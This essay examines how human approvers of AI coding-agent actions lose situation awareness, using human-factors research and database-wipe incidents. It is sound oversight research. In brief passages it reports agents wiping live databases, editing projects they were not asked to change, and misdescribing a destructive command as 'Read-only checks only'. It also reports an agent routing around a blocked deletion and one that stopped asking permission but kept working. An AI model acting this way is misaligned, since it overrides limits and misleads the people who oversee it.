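# Situation awareness and the approval of single AI agent actions

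## What an approver sees and what situation awareness means

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal through a series of actions on files, programs, websites or other tools. Each action the agent requests, such as running a command, editing a file or sending a message, is a tool call. Agents carry out many tool calls without asking anyone, but before some of them the software pauses the agent and shows a person a message asking whether to allow or refuse the call. That message is an approval prompt, and the person who answers it is the approver.

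Approving an agent's actions one at a time assumes that a person who sees one action can tell whether it will do harm, but that person has often seen little of what came before it. Researchers who study pilots, plant operators and other people who work with automation use the term "situation awareness" for the knowledge this judgment requires. They have spent some four decades studying how people who supervise machines lose it. It is less clear whether their findings apply to someone who approves an agent's commands, because an approver need not watch continuously and may never have seen the task at all.

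### One session and its prompt

Suppose a developer maintains a program that sends out bills, and some of its tests have begun to fail. She asks a coding agent to find and fix the fault. The agent searches the code, reads a dozen files, and then stops to ask permission to edit one of them. She allows edits for the rest of the session and turns to her email. The agent edits four more files, including a settings file that names the database the program connects to. Ten minutes later, the agent asks permission to run the tests. She looks at the prompt and allows or refuses the command.

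Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, would halt at these same points in its Manual mode. It needs approval to run shell commands (text instructions to the operating system) and edit files, but not to read or search them, and an approval of edits can last until the session ends. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, can do more without approval. In its "Ask for approval" mode, it can edit files and run routine commands in the current workspace, and it asks only before using the internet or going beyond the workspace. The first prompt of a Codex session can therefore come after many edits that nobody had to look at. Under OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, a connected app's tool call always needs approval if the tool is labeled destructive.

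Anthropic publishes a picture of the Claude Code prompt for a test run. The prompt is titled "Bash command" (Bash is the program that interprets the command) and shows a short description, "Run the test suite", the command itself, `npm test`, and a notice that it requires approval. The user is asked whether to proceed and has four options: yes; yes, and no more prompts for `npm test` commands; yes, and a switch to a mode that prompts less; no. The only other contents are a tip about that mode and two keyboard hints. All of this concerns the one command, but what `npm test` will actually do depends on the task state. The task state is the goal, the earlier actions and the present condition of the systems involved, and the prompt shows none of it. A developer at her own terminal can scroll up through the action history, the ordered record of what the agent has done so far, but she doesn't have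 to.

Anthropic designed the approval prompt to offer answers that widen the agent's permissions only when it can show everything those answers would allow. The approver can therefore see how far a permission reaches, but may still not know what the command will do. Most prompts also accept a comment. The agent receives a comment on "No" as the reason for the refusal and keeps working, but it receives a comment on "Yes" only after the command has run. A developer who wants to know which database the tests will use therefore has to refuse or cancel before asking.

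Fewer people now see such prompts at every step. In late 2026, interactive Claude Code sessions start by default in auto mode, where a second model, a classifier, reviews the agent's actions in place of the person. Anthropic still advises against treating auto mode as a replacement for review of sensitive operations. Prompts remain in Manual mode, the default for organisations that use Anthropic's configuration for American health-privacy law, and wherever a user has written a rule requiring one. The remaining prompts are probably about more consequential actions, and they interrupt someone who has had less reason to watch.

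### Who answers

The developer in the example started the task and then stopped following it. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) point out in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that such a user is both pursuing her own purpose with the agent and overseeing it. Products increasingly let her oversee it remotely. OpenAI's *Work with Codex from anywhere* (2026) presents the phone as a way to approve the agent's next step. In *Push Notifications for Permission Requests During Remote Sessions*, a user on OpenAI's forum asked for alerts so that they could answer prompts "without constantly monitoring the session". Such an approver has gaps in her knowledge, but she chose the goal, knows the program, and may remember the first few steps.

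A colleague on call has no such foundation, and neither does a manager who gets the prompt on a phone between meetings. Anthropic lets Claude Code forward approval prompts to remote chat channels, and warns session owners that anyone who can reply through the channel can approve or deny tool use in the session. Untether is a small program that relays agent sessions to a chat. According to Little Bear Apps' *Interactive approval*, any permitted user can answer prompts from Untether's scheduled runs, because those runs have no originator.

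The goal is one of the things these people do not know, so they cannot judge whether a request fits the task, which is one of the tests approvers rely on most. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. Of the 107 who went on to the questions about permissions, 67.3% said they were less likely to grant a request that did not align with the task.

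### Situation awareness

The human-factors researcher Mica Endsley gave the usual definition of situation awareness in 1988. *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a review by a committee of the U.S. National Academies, reproduces it with three levels marked. Level 1 is perception of the relevant elements in one's surroundings, level 2 is comprehension of what they mean, and level 3 is projection of their status into the near future.

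Suppose the settings file that the agent edited in the billing program now points to the live customer database instead of a test copy. The developer has level 1 awareness if she knows that the file changed and which database it now points to. She has level 2 if she also understands that the tests empty the tables before they begin, and that these are now the real tables. She has level 3 if she also foresees that shortly after she answers "Yes", the customers' records will be gone and tonight's bills will not go out. She can have level 1 without level 2, since she might know which database the file points to but never connect it with what the tests do. Asking whether the action fits the task would not alert her to the problem, because she wanted the agent to run the tests.

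The National Academies cite a meta-analysis in which Endsley found 47 studies, from military operations and a variety of other fields, where situation awareness predicted how well people performed. This count is weak evidence without the number of negative studies. Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan, in *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations*, a chapter on military command, note that the correlation between awareness and performance is a matter of debate. There is reason to expect only a weak correlation in approvals, because a person who refuses every command that touches a database will stop the harmful one while knowing nothing about it, along with a good deal of harmless work. Awareness should improve an approver's ability to tell harmful commands from harmless ones, which a count of refusals alone cannot measure.

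Endsley's idea extends to teams, which matters for the colleague on call. A team has situation awareness to the degree that every member has the awareness his or her own responsibilities require, so it is not enough for someone else on the team to have the information. A complete log on the developer's machine therefore does not improve the awareness of the manager with the phone, and neither does whatever the agent has stored about its own earlier steps. Mitchell and colleagues list what an approver would have to keep in mind at each decision: the agent's goals, its plan over several steps, its prior actions, its current state of execution and possible unintended outcomes. Their position paper argues from other people's studies, and the list is best read as a description of what the job requires, not as evidence of how many approvers fall short.

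### Supervisory control and the out-of-the-loop problem

Engineers had a term for the developer's working arrangement, supervisory control, long before coding agents existed. Cummings and colleagues, following the engineer Thomas Sheridan, define it as a human operator interacting intermittently with a computer that is connected to the process the operator wants to control. The operator gives commands and receives feedback through the computer. The process continues between interactions, and the operator sees feedback only as the computer displays it. The Patriot missile system has a semi-automatic mode in which an operator must approve each launch. This is called management by consent. In its automatic mode, an example of management by exception, the system launches unless the operator vetoes the decision within about 15 seconds. An approval prompt is management by consent. The agent waits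 for an answer, so the approver generally has more time than a Patriot operator, though not necessarily more information.

The out-of-the-loop performance problem is that people who oversee automation become less able to notice a failure and deal with it because they have not been doing the work. The National Academies trace this to low situation awareness, which they attribute partly to poor monitoring, lapses of vigilance and misplaced trust, partly to automated systems that give little feedback on what they are doing, and partly to people being less engaged when a machine has taken over their task. This account fits the developer who went off to read her email, but it fits the colleague on call less well, because he was never in the loop and had no awareness to lose. Both may know equally little when the prompt appears, but the developer can draw on memory. Measures that keep people engaged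 during the work cannot help the colleague, because he was not there.

### What awareness loss is not

Three other weaknesses also lead approvers to click "Yes", and writers on oversight often mention them alongside low awareness. Automation bias is the tendency to defer to a machine's advice even when it is wrong. An approver with this bias may have noticed the database name and felt uneasy, but concluded that the agent must have had a reason for the change. Complacency is checking too little because the machine is usually right. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments and found that it occurs when people do several tasks at once and manual tasks compete with the automated task for their attention. Habituation is the decline in attention to a message that someone has seen many times. Salerno and colleagues interviewed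 a practitioner who used to worry about permissions, but the requests came to look alike, and "after that, I stopped caring". In their survey, 33.6% said they had become less careful over time.

Awareness loss differs from all of these because it is a lack of knowledge. A sceptical, rested approver who reads every word of her first prompt of the day can still have no idea which database the tests will empty. The weaknesses do reinforce one another. Complacency while the agent works leaves the approver ignorant by the time the prompt arrives, and an ignorant approver has little basis for questioning the machine's suggestion. But the remedies differ, and approval rates alone will not show which one a person needs. Salerno and colleagues cite an approval rate of 93% for prompts in Claude Code. That rate fits any of these explanations, but it would fit equally well if approvers were careful and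 their agents seldom requested anything harmful.

### Three reasons for a wrong approval

When an approver allows an action she would have refused had she known what it would do, there are three possible causes. The prompt may have lacked the information she needed, she may not have read that information, or she may have read it without understanding what it meant for the task.

In the billing example the information is missing, because nothing in the prompt connects `npm test` with the live database. If the prompt included a line with the database's name, the developer could still make the same mistake by pressing "Yes" without looking at the line, or by reading the name without knowing that the tests empty tables. In Endsley's terms, an approver lacks level 1 awareness whether the information is missing or unread, while failing to understand information she has read is a failure at level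 2 or 3. The difference between missing and unread information matters in practice because a longer prompt may supply what was missing but make the approver more likely to leave something unread. Automation bias can lead to a mistake even when the approver has situation awareness. Someone who reads and understands the line but defers to the agent anyway does not need more information about the task.

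Of the three reasons, people most readily admit to not reading the information. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 47.7% said that they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% that they skim them and 20.6% that they approve by default. These self-reports seem inconsistent with another answer, since 70.1% of the same sample said that they pay close attention to permissions. Poor understanding is harder to detect by asking people, because someone who has misunderstood a command usually does not know it. While 73.0% of survey respondents believed that they fully understood what their agents do, almost half of the interviewees, who had to explain themselves at length, described their understanding as partial or absent.

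The reason for a wrong approval is seldom obvious. One interviewee approved an action expecting one thing, and the agent did another. The prompt may have left out the decisive fact, or he may have skimmed past it or read it and drawn the wrong conclusion. To tell which happened, an investigator would need to know what was on the screen, whether the interviewee looked at it, and what he took it to mean.

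## How automation reduces awareness

In 1995 Endsley and E. O. Kiris proposed three routes by which people who oversee automation lose awareness: they monitor the work less well, they process information passively, and the automation changes the feedback they receive. Automation can also erode manual skill, even in a pilot who knows what the aircraft is doing. Endsley's slides *Flight Crews & Modern Aircraft* (2000) list this loss of skill separately from the loss of awareness.

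### Monitoring, passive processing and feedback

Monitoring suffers because automation leaves people little to do except wait for something to go wrong. Their attention fades over a long watch, and they see less need to watch a machine that has worked well. They usually have other tasks to turn to, since automation is often meant to free them for those tasks. *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving* (2014), a review of driving studies, found that drivers who took up other tasks had worse situation awareness than drivers in manual control. This was true of both adaptive cruise control, which manages speed and following distance, and highly automated driving. According to the review, drivers using adaptive cruise control still have to attend to the road, while those in highly automated cars are free to look away. The developer's agent likewise left her free to turn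 to her email.

Passive processing can reduce awareness even in someone who never looks away. To choose an action, a person has to find the relevant facts, relate them to the goal and compare the options. Someone who watches a machine choose can follow every step without doing any of this. Psychologists have also found that people remember what they produce better than what they read, a finding called the generation effect. *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* (Kaber and Endsley, 1997) uses the term "passive information processor" for a person who observes another controller's actions and agrees or disagrees with them. It explicitly counts people who accept or reject a computer's actions as out of the loop, so by its definition a person who answers approval prompts is still out of the loop.

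Automation changes the feedback a person receives because the machine stands between the person and the work. Kaber and Endsley describe a Boeing 747 with a gradually failing engine. The autopilot compensated for the loss of power, so the pilot did not notice the failure until the autopilot could no longer compensate. The aircraft stalled and fell thousands of feet, and the crew recovered it seconds before it would have hit the Pacific.

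A display can also be accurate but omit something important. Endsley's slides analyse the crash of a Boeing 757 near Cali, Colombia. Air traffic control had cleared the crew for an approach via a beacon called Rozo, which their map labelled R. They entered R into the flight computer, where it stood for Romeo, a different beacon near Bogotá, and the aircraft banked away from Cali. The crew took more than a minute to notice, then several minutes to work out what had happened. The computer showed the route they had entered as a clear line, but it didn't show the terrain. They turned back towards Cali while still descending, aware of their altitude but apparently not of how close the ground was. Endsley classes their confusion about the automation as a loss of level 2 awareness, which is understanding. The description "Run the test suite" in the billing example was similarly accurate but incomplete.

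### The navigation experiment

Endsley and Kiris tested their account on a car-navigation task in which an expert system (a program that recommends decisions) could help participants choose a route. They compared five levels of automation. At the lowest, participants decided and acted without help. With decision support, the system made suggestions and the participant decided. With consent, the system chose and acted only if the participant agreed. With a veto, it acted unless the participant objected. Under full automation, it acted alone. Some questions tested whether participants had taken in the facts of the situation, and others tested whether they understood what the facts meant for the journey. At some point the expert system failed, and participants had to make the decisions themselves.

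Participants with low awareness took longer to decide after the failure. Those who had worked with automation knew the facts about as well as those who had done the work by hand, but they understood less well what those facts meant. Endsley and Kiris concluded that the shift from active to passive processing was the most likely cause. Poor monitoring explains the result less well, because people who had stopped watching should have missed the facts too.

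An investigator who tested an approver only on the facts could therefore wrongly conclude that the approver was well informed. If approvers behave like the participants in this experiment, many wrong approvals will come from approvers who read the relevant information but did not understand it.

Consent, the middle of the five conditions, is the closest to an approval prompt. The intermediate levels as a group did better than full automation, but consent did not stand out among them. This follows from a later meta-analysis by Linda Onnasch and colleagues, who ranked the conditions of each experiment by which differences were statistically significant. For this experiment, they calculated a rank correlation of −0.84 between the degree of automation and awareness, and the same figure for performance after the failure. With five conditions, that value arises only if three neighbouring conditions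 tie and every other comparison goes in the expected direction, so consent must be one of the three.

Requiring consent had a better result in *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human-machine system performance* (2014), a study of pilots. The computer located and identified a target, and under partial automation the pilot kept final control over releasing the weapon. Pilots responded faster on a monitoring measure under partial automation than under full automation, and the study recommends leaving the final release to them. Having to authorise the last step probably kept them more alert. A quick response is evidence of attention, but an attentive pilot can still release a weapon at the wrong target. Fewer studies have directly tested whether people refuse the proposals they should refuse, though one did so with airline pilots.

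### Levels of automation

If awareness depends on how much of a task is automated, designers need a way to describe the degree of automation. Endsley and Kaber (1999), in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, explored a ten-level scale that Kaber and Endsley had set out in a 1997 paper. Each level assigns four functions to the human, the computer or both: monitoring the system, generating options, selecting one and implementing it. The human and computer share monitoring at every level except the two extremes.

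| Level | Generates options | Selects | Implements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Manual control | Human | Human | Human |
| 2. Action support | Human | Human | Both |
| 3. Batch processing | Human | Human | Computer |
| 4. Shared control | Both | Human | Both |
| 5. Decision support | Both | Human | Computer |
| 6. Blended decision making | Both | Both | Computer |
| 7. Rigid system | Computer | Human | Computer |
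| 8. Automated decision making | Both | Computer | Computer |
| 9. Supervisory control | Computer | Computer | Computer |
| 10. Full automation | Computer | Computer | Computer |

An approval prompt doesn't exactly match any of these levels. The agent generates the action and carries it out, and the approver takes part only in the selection, by saying yes or no. Blended decision making is the closest level, but there the person also helps generate the options.

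Kaber and Endsley tested all ten levels with 30 university students. Coloured boxes of various sizes moved towards a deadline at the centre of a screen, and the students earned rewards for eliminating boxes and incurred penalties for any that got through. There were always too many boxes to eliminate them all, so the students had to plan. Each student completed four ten-minute trials. In two of them, the automation failed three times at random intervals and the student had manual control for one minute. In the other two, the researchers froze the simulation at three random moments and asked questions that tested perception, comprehension and projection.

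As in the navigation experiment, only comprehension differed between the levels, but here some levels of automation improved it. Students understood the state of their tasks better at levels 6, 8, 9 and 10, where the computer made or shared the selection, than under manual control or at the other levels. Kaber and Endsley attributed this to workload, since students who had to plan and select for themselves had less time to take in the screen. So automation can improve awareness when people would otherwise be too busy to think. An approver may not get that benefit, having only one command to judge and no approaching boxes to deal with, though a manager answering prompts between meetings might be busy enough to benefit.

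Recovery from failure followed a different pattern from comprehension. Students were slowest to regain control at levels 3 and 8, which let them queue up boxes for the computer to process. Kaber and Endsley think these students were concentrating on upcoming tasks and so neglected the system's current state. Level 8 was among the best for comprehension and among the worst for recovery, so it is hard to treat awareness as a single quantity that automation reduces. A developer who drafts her next three requests while the agent works on the current one may neglect the current one in the same way.

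### Eighteen experiments together

In 2014, Onnasch and colleagues combined 18 experiments that had each compared two or more degrees of automation. Few of the experiments reported effect sizes, so the researchers used ranks. For each experiment, they ranked the conditions from less to more automation, ranked the results by which differences were significant, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings (Kendall's tau, which runs from −1 to +1). They then averaged the correlations across experiments.

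In a meta-analysis, the more automation there was, the better people and machines together did at the routine task (average correlation +0.51 across 16 studies). But when the automation failed and people had to do the task themselves, those who had used more automation did worse (−0.34 across nine studies). The National Academies call this the lumberjack effect, after the saying about trees that "the higher they are, the farther they fall."

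The evidence on awareness is weaker. The average correlation between automation and awareness was −0.29 across 11 studies, and it barely reached significance on a one-tailed test (p = 0.049). Five studies found that awareness fell with more automation, four found no effect and two found that it rose. Both studies that found a rise were by Endsley and Kaber, and one of them was the study with the boxes. Onnasch and colleagues advise caution about this result.

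The meta-analysis also places the point at which the harm sets in between automation that helps people analyse information and automation that helps them select an action. Six studies compared systems on either side of this boundary, but according to the meta-analysis's own table, only two of them measured performance after a breakdown. The correlation with that performance was −0.90, far stronger than in the full set. This figure looks alarming for people who approve a coding agent's actions, because the agent selects nearly all of them itself and is therefore well past the boundary. The boundary makes sense given the generation effect, but two studies cannot establish where it lies.

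Endsley (2017), in *From Here to Autonomy*, concluded more generally that as a system becomes more autonomous and reliable, its operators become less aware and less able to take over when needed. She called this the automation conundrum. Her statement, as the National Academies quote it, covers automating more functions, for longer periods, at higher levels and over longer sequences of tasks. Coding agents have grown in all these ways. If she is right, an agent's approver will know less as the agent improves, a worry that Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi also raise about agents. This does not necessarily make the improved agent more dangerous overall. For example, if it proposes two harmful actions instead of ten, at most two get through even if the approver catches neither, compared with five when the approver caught half of the ten.

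The National Academies found that intermediate levels of automation give people better awareness than full automation, but generally not enough to overcome the out-of-the-loop problem. Designers had long hoped that such levels would avoid the problem by keeping the person involved. Onnasch and colleagues found no level below which automation's benefits came without drawbacks. Requiring approval for some steps is itself an intermediate level of automation, so neither finding gives much reason to expect that the requirement alone will keep approvers informed.

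### Whether lost awareness explains anything

Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel objected in 2004 that the account may be circular. An investigator might say that a crew flew into a mountain because they had lost situation awareness, then cite the crash as evidence that they had lost it. The term then renames the accident without explaining it, and since every error can count as proof of lost awareness, no evidence could count against the account.

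Some of the best-known statistics in the field are open to this objection. Endsley's slides cite her review of major airline accidents from 1989 to 1992, which found that problems with situation awareness were a major causal factor in 88% of the accidents associated with human error. Reviewers who know that a crew made a fatal mistake can easily conclude that the crew misunderstood the situation. The meta-analysis has a milder form of the same weakness, because it measured awareness partly by direct questioning and partly by errors, such as following wrong advice from the automation. Any correlation it found between automation and lost awareness is therefore partly a correlation between automation and mistakes.

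Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens replied in 2008 that situation awareness is distinct from concepts such as attention, memory, workload, decision making and performance, and that researchers can measure it separately. Wickens also judged the concept "viable and important" in *Situation Awareness* (2008), a review of Endsley's work and its influence.

The objection that this explanation is circular fails where researchers measured awareness separately from performance. Kaber and Endsley questioned their students in different trials from those in which the automation failed, so they did not infer poor comprehension from slow recovery. Their results also partly contradicted the theory, since comprehension improved at high levels of automation, and a circular explanation could not have been contradicted. The objection still applies to anyone who concludes that a developer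 lacked awareness only because she approved a destructive command. She may have understood the command but deferred to the agent or been in a hurry.

### Students and control rooms

Jamieson and Skraaning, who study control rooms, raise a different criticism. They accept that awareness is real and measurable but have reservations about using experimental data to predict performance in any reasonably complex system. In their view, complex systems differ in kind from simple ones and behave in ways that can't be predicted from their parts. They would rather study such settings directly and draw design principles from what they find. In their own experiments with licensed operators in a nuclear plant simulator, they did not find the trade-off that the meta-analysis describes.

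This criticism has some merit, because students took part in 14 of the 18 studies and only three studies used experts in a highly realistic simulation. Onnasch and colleagues found that participants' expertise made no difference to the pattern, but with three expert studies they could have detected only a very large difference. One of the 18, an air traffic control experiment by Metzger and Parasuraman, showed no effect of automation on any of the six measures in the meta-analysis.

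Endsley and Kaber both defended levels of automation against critics in 2018. According to the National Academies' summary, they argued that the levels give a precise meaning to "semi-autonomous", allow researchers to study the effects of automation systematically, can change while a system is running, and concern decisions that designers have to make anyway. These are good reasons to keep describing systems by level. They answer critics such as Dekker and David Woods, who called the levels unscientific or rigid, better than they answer Jamieson and Skraaning, who doubt that the levels can predict what control room operators will notice.

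Software work probably resembles a control room more than a screen of coloured boxes. A developer knows her own program, has read such commands before, and works with tools whose effects depend on one another in ways that nobody has fully mapped. Her expertise may protect her understanding more than ten minutes of practice could protect a student's. No number from the meta-analysis, including −0.29, is a sound estimate of how much awareness an approver loses.

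### From taking over control to approving a step

The theory was developed for people who may have to take control of a system while it is running. An approver's position differs in three ways: the process has stopped, the approver can intervene just by refusing, and the approver may never have been part of the task.

The agent waits for approval, which removes much of the harm measured in the experiments. Low awareness made participants in the navigation task slower to decide, and queuing made the students slower to recover. A delay of seconds may be fatal in an aircraft, but it does little harm when an approver uses the time and has an action history to read.

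The halt also solves part of the monitoring problem. The National Academies observe that making a system more transparent helps only once a person is paying attention to it, and an approval prompt draws that attention. But it does so only at steps that require approval. The developer in the billing example had already allowed edits, so no prompt drew her attention to the edit that mattered. Even when a prompt does appear, she lacks the facts she needs to answer it if she monitored the agent poorly beforehand. The halt gives her time to think, but it does not reverse the effects of passive processing, because she still has not chosen any of the steps that led to this one.

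The approver's task is easier in some ways because she can refuse a command without knowing the right one, and she does not need practice at doing the agent's work by hand. Losing manual skill therefore matters much less, and the correlation of −0.34 for performance after a breakdown does not directly apply to her because it reflects skill as well as awareness. She still needs enough skill to read a command and recognise what it would do, and it is unclear whether people keep that skill when they stop writing commands themselves.

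The approver's task is harder in another way. When the automation failed in Kaber and Endsley's trials, the computer stopped doing its part and the students had to do it themselves. They did not have to decide whether an action the computer proposed was bad. A harmful tool call comes from an agent that seems to be working normally, and it appears in the same kind of box as the harmless calls before it. The recovery experiments therefore provide little evidence of how often an approver would notice a harmful call. Studies of people who follow wrong advice from a working machine are a closer match, and the meta-analysis counted such errors as signs of poor awareness.

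The theory fits the colleague on call least well, because he was never in the loop, and all the experiments compared people who took part in a task to different degrees. He has had no reason to grow complacent during this session, so he might be more sceptical than the developer. Of the three routes, only feedback applies to him fully, because he can learn about the task only from the prompt and anything else he can open.

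He is also worse off than anyone in the navigation experiment. Those participants knew the facts but had a poor understanding of what they meant, whereas he starts with neither. A log of the agent's steps would give him the facts, but he would then be in roughly the same position as the participants when the expert system failed, understanding poorly what the facts meant for his decision.

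## What a single tool call does not reveal

An approver can refuse some harmful commands without knowing anything about the task. Erasing a computer's main drive, for example, is a bad idea in almost any session. Other commands are harmful only because of what the user wanted or what the agent did earlier, and these are much harder to recognise from the approval prompt.

Suppose the developer of the billing program asks her agent to reset the test database, which means deleting everything in it and rebuilding the tables empty. At step 4 the agent finds that a settings file is missing and copies one from another folder. That file points to the live customer database. At step 11 the agent requests `prisma migrate reset`, a command from the database tool Prisma that wipes whichever database is specified in the settings. The prompt shows only the command. The developer asked for a reset, so she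 presses "Yes" and loses her customers' records.

### Three classes of harmful step

In the first class, the harm is visible in the command itself. Salerno and colleagues interviewed a practitioner whose agent had asked to delete the C drive, the main drive of a Windows computer. To refuse that, an approver has to notice what the command is and know what such commands do. Knowing what they do is general knowledge, so level 1 awareness of the situation is enough.

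In the second class, only someone who knows the goal can see the harm. If the developer had asked for a list of the tables, she would know that a database reset did not belong in the task, but the colleague on call would not, because developers often reset databases. Another interviewee asked an agent to change one project and found that it had changed others in the same workspace. Each of those edits could have looked normal to someone who did not know which project he meant. This class requires level 2 awareness, because the approver has to relate the action to the goal.

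The third class is state-dependent harm, which follows from the task state and cannot be seen in the text of the tool call. The reset at step 11 is an example. The command is ordinary and fits the goal, but the settings now point to the live database, and the prompt leaves this out. As with the test run, the developer needs all three levels of awareness to refuse the command for the right reason, and all three depend on that fact.

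| Class of harm | Example | What the approver must know | Awareness needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible in the command | Delete the C drive | What the command does | Level 1 |
| Visible to someone who knows the goal | Reset a database when the user wanted a list of its tables | What the user asked for | Level 2 |
| State-dependent | Reset the "test" database after step 4 | Which database the settings now name | All three levels |

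How much a single tool call reveals depends on the reader. Someone who cannot read commands will not see harm in any of them, while an expert may see a warning in a detail that most people would miss.

### Databases that agents have wiped

Alexey Grigorev, who runs free courses for data engineers, lost a live database in much the same way as the developer in the example. As he described in Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, he was using Claude Code with Terraform, a tool that creates and deletes cloud resources and keeps a file listing the ones it manages. He had moved to a new laptop without that file, so Terraform began to create duplicates of everything. He told the agent to delete the duplicates and leave production, the live system, alone. Meanwhile he brought over the original file in an archive, and the agent unpacked it into the working folder, so Terraform's list now described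 the live system. The agent then suggested running `terraform destroy` instead of deleting the duplicates one by one, and Grigorev agreed.

The command's name is a warning, but he wanted to destroy things. He teaches Terraform and knew exactly what the command does, but he had not noticed that the list had changed. No approval prompt failed here, because he was running the agent without permission checks and agreed in conversation. A prompt that showed only the command would have given him no new information anyway. He also says that he would never have unpacked the file and then run the command if he had been working by hand. That is one man's guess about himself, but it is what the theory of passive processing would predict.

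A second case, reported in *How to Forensically Investigate a Database Wipe* (2026) by the blogging software company Wisp, is less clear-cut. An agent at Wisp wiped the company's live database while trying to inspect it. Someone had left a settings file with live credentials in the folder where the agent was working. Wisp calls the file the enabling condition and says that without it, the same command would have hit a local database and done no damage. However, the command also told Prisma to use the database `$PROD` as its "shadow", a scratch copy that Prisma empties and rebuilds. An approver who knew what Prisma does to a shadow database could have seen the danger in the text, but to everyone else the command would have looked like a routine comparison.

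The AI Incident Database lists another wipe on 28 July 2026. According to the Russian security site SecurityLab, that agent also gave Prisma the live database as its shadow database, and the reset wiped all 22 tables of a developer's personal project. Nobody had to confirm the command. These cases show that state-dependent harm happens, but not how often, because nobody writes up the resets that went well.

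Prisma has tried to make such accidents less likely. Its *stop your ai agent dropping your database* traces most of the data loss that agents cause to a handful of commands and says `prisma migrate reset` has historically been the worst of them. The page promotes a new version of the product, so its account of the old one may be unflattering. *ORM 6.15.0, AI Safety Guardrails for Destructive Commands & More* describes an earlier release that detects when a coding agent is running the reset and asks for explicit confirmation. This should stop an agent from resetting a database when nobody wanted a reset. But the developer in the example did want one, so she would confirm it unless the confirmation request named the database she was about to lose.

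### Why attention does not help

Two sessions can reach step 11 with the same approval prompt even if the agent copied the wrong settings file at step 4 in one and the right file in the other. An approver who sees only that prompt cannot tell the sessions apart, so her decision cannot depend on which file the agent copied.

It follows that her catch rate (the share of harmful actions she refuses) must equal her false alarm rate (the share of harmless actions she refuses). Call the probability that she refuses this prompt *q*. She may refuse always, never, or when she is in a cautious mood. Since the prompt is identical in the two kinds of session, *q* is the same in both:

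catch rate = P(refuse | harmful) = *q* = P(refuse | harmless) = false alarm rate

Suppose that 1,000 such prompts arrive and 20 of them are harmful. If she refuses 30%, she can expect to stop 6 harmful resets and 294 harmless ones. If she refuses 60%, she can expect to stop 12 harmful resets and 588 harmless ones. Whatever her refusal rate, she can expect to stop 49 harmless resets for every harmful one, which is the ratio among the prompts. Attention might change *q*, because thinking hard about resets may make her warier of them. But she learns nothing about step 4 by rereading the command, so her refusal rates for harmful and harmless resets change together.

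The argument fails if the approver can perceive any difference between the two sessions. A developer who remembers the copied file or scrolls up to look for it has such a clue, but a colleague answering on his phone probably does not. The argument also covers only prompts that look the same. Across a mixture of commands, a careful approver can do far better than a careless one by rejecting commands that delete the C drive. Her overall catch rate could be high even though she cannot tell a harmful reset from a harmless one.

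### What the answers cost

Whether she should allow the reset depends on the costs of the two possible mistakes. Suppose that 2 in 100 of these prompts are harmful, that approving a harmful one costs 100 units and that refusing a harmless one costs 5. The average costs per prompt are then:

- approve everything: 0.02 × 100 = 2
- refuse everything: 0.98 × 5 = 4.9

If she refuses a share *q* of the prompts, the average loss is 2(1 − *q*) + 4.9*q*, or 2 + 2.9*q*. The loss rises with every refusal, so it is lowest when she approves everything, even though that catches nothing. An approver who clicks "Yes" without looking is therefore doing as well as anyone could with that prompt. An observer might diagnose complacency or habituation, but correcting either would not save any databases.

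The result depends on how often prompts are harmful and how large the loss from a harmful approval is. With 2 harmful prompts in 100, approving everything loses less than refusing everything only if the loss from a harmful approval is less than 49 times the loss from a needless refusal, or 245 units here. If a unit is a minute, a needless refusal wastes five minutes and the threshold is about four hours. Losing a live database can easily waste more time than that. Grigorev waited 24 hours for the cloud provider to make his backup available. If a harmful approval loses 24 hours, or 1,440 units, refusing everything becomes the better policy once about 1 prompt in 290 is harmful.

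The approver contributes nothing if the best policy is to approve everything or to refuse everything. In the first case, the software could run the command without interrupting her. In the second, it could block the command, and she could do her resets by hand. Her judgement helps only if she can tell some harmful prompts from harmless ones.

### One line that names the database

If the prompt also has a line naming the database the command will reset, either `billing-test` or `billing-live`, the two sessions no longer produce the same prompt, so the catch rate and the false alarm rate can differ. An approver who always reads the line and refuses only when it names the live database has a catch rate of 100% and a false alarm rate of zero. The average loss falls from 2 units to zero.

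People will not use the line perfectly. With a catch rate *c* and a false alarm rate *f*, the average loss per prompt is 2(1 − *c*) + 4.9*f*. If she catches 80% of the harmful resets and refuses 2% of the harmless ones, the loss is about 0.5, a quarter of what it was without the line. But if the line makes her so nervous that she also refuses 40% of the harmless resets, the loss rises to 2.36, and she would do better to approve everything. The line helps only if her catch rate is more than 2.45 times her false alarm rate. Reading it also takes time. In the 80% case with few false alarms, the line saves about 1.5 units per prompt, so it is not worth adding if the time spent reading it is worth more than that.

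All this assumes that the line is true. To ensure that, the software would have to take the name from the settings the command is about to use, not from the agent's description of its own action. Just before the command that wiped Wisp's database, the agent wrote that it was doing "Read-only checks only". If a prompt had used those words as its description, they would have falsely reassured the approver.

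The calculation also depends on her knowing what the names mean. A colleague from another team might read the line and still approve the reset because he doesn't know that `billing-live` holds real customers' data, particularly if its actual name is something like `db-prod-eu-2`.

Finally, a refusal saves the full 100 units only if it prevents the harm. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees refused several requests while debugging with Codex. After a while the agent stopped asking but kept working, and he could not tell whether it was still respecting the limits he had set. Grigorev repeats a story he saw online about a Codex agent whose deletion command was blocked, so it wrote a short program that deleted the files anyway. If agents often find another way, a refusal saves less than 100 units, and any line that leads to refusals is worth less too.

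### What practitioners see and what they go by

The interviews and survey by Salerno and colleagues give some idea of how much of the task state approvers see. Their interviewees understood agents mainly through outputs, changed files, logs and the reasoning that agents display. They were less sure how an agent decides what to do, when it asks for permission and how it uses data. One said he could not tell what instructions the subagents (helper agents that the main agent starts) were following. Another found individual permission messages easy to understand but no longer knew what the agent was doing once he bypassed permissions. Of the 115 survey respondents, 62.6% expressed doubt about whether agents do what they claim.

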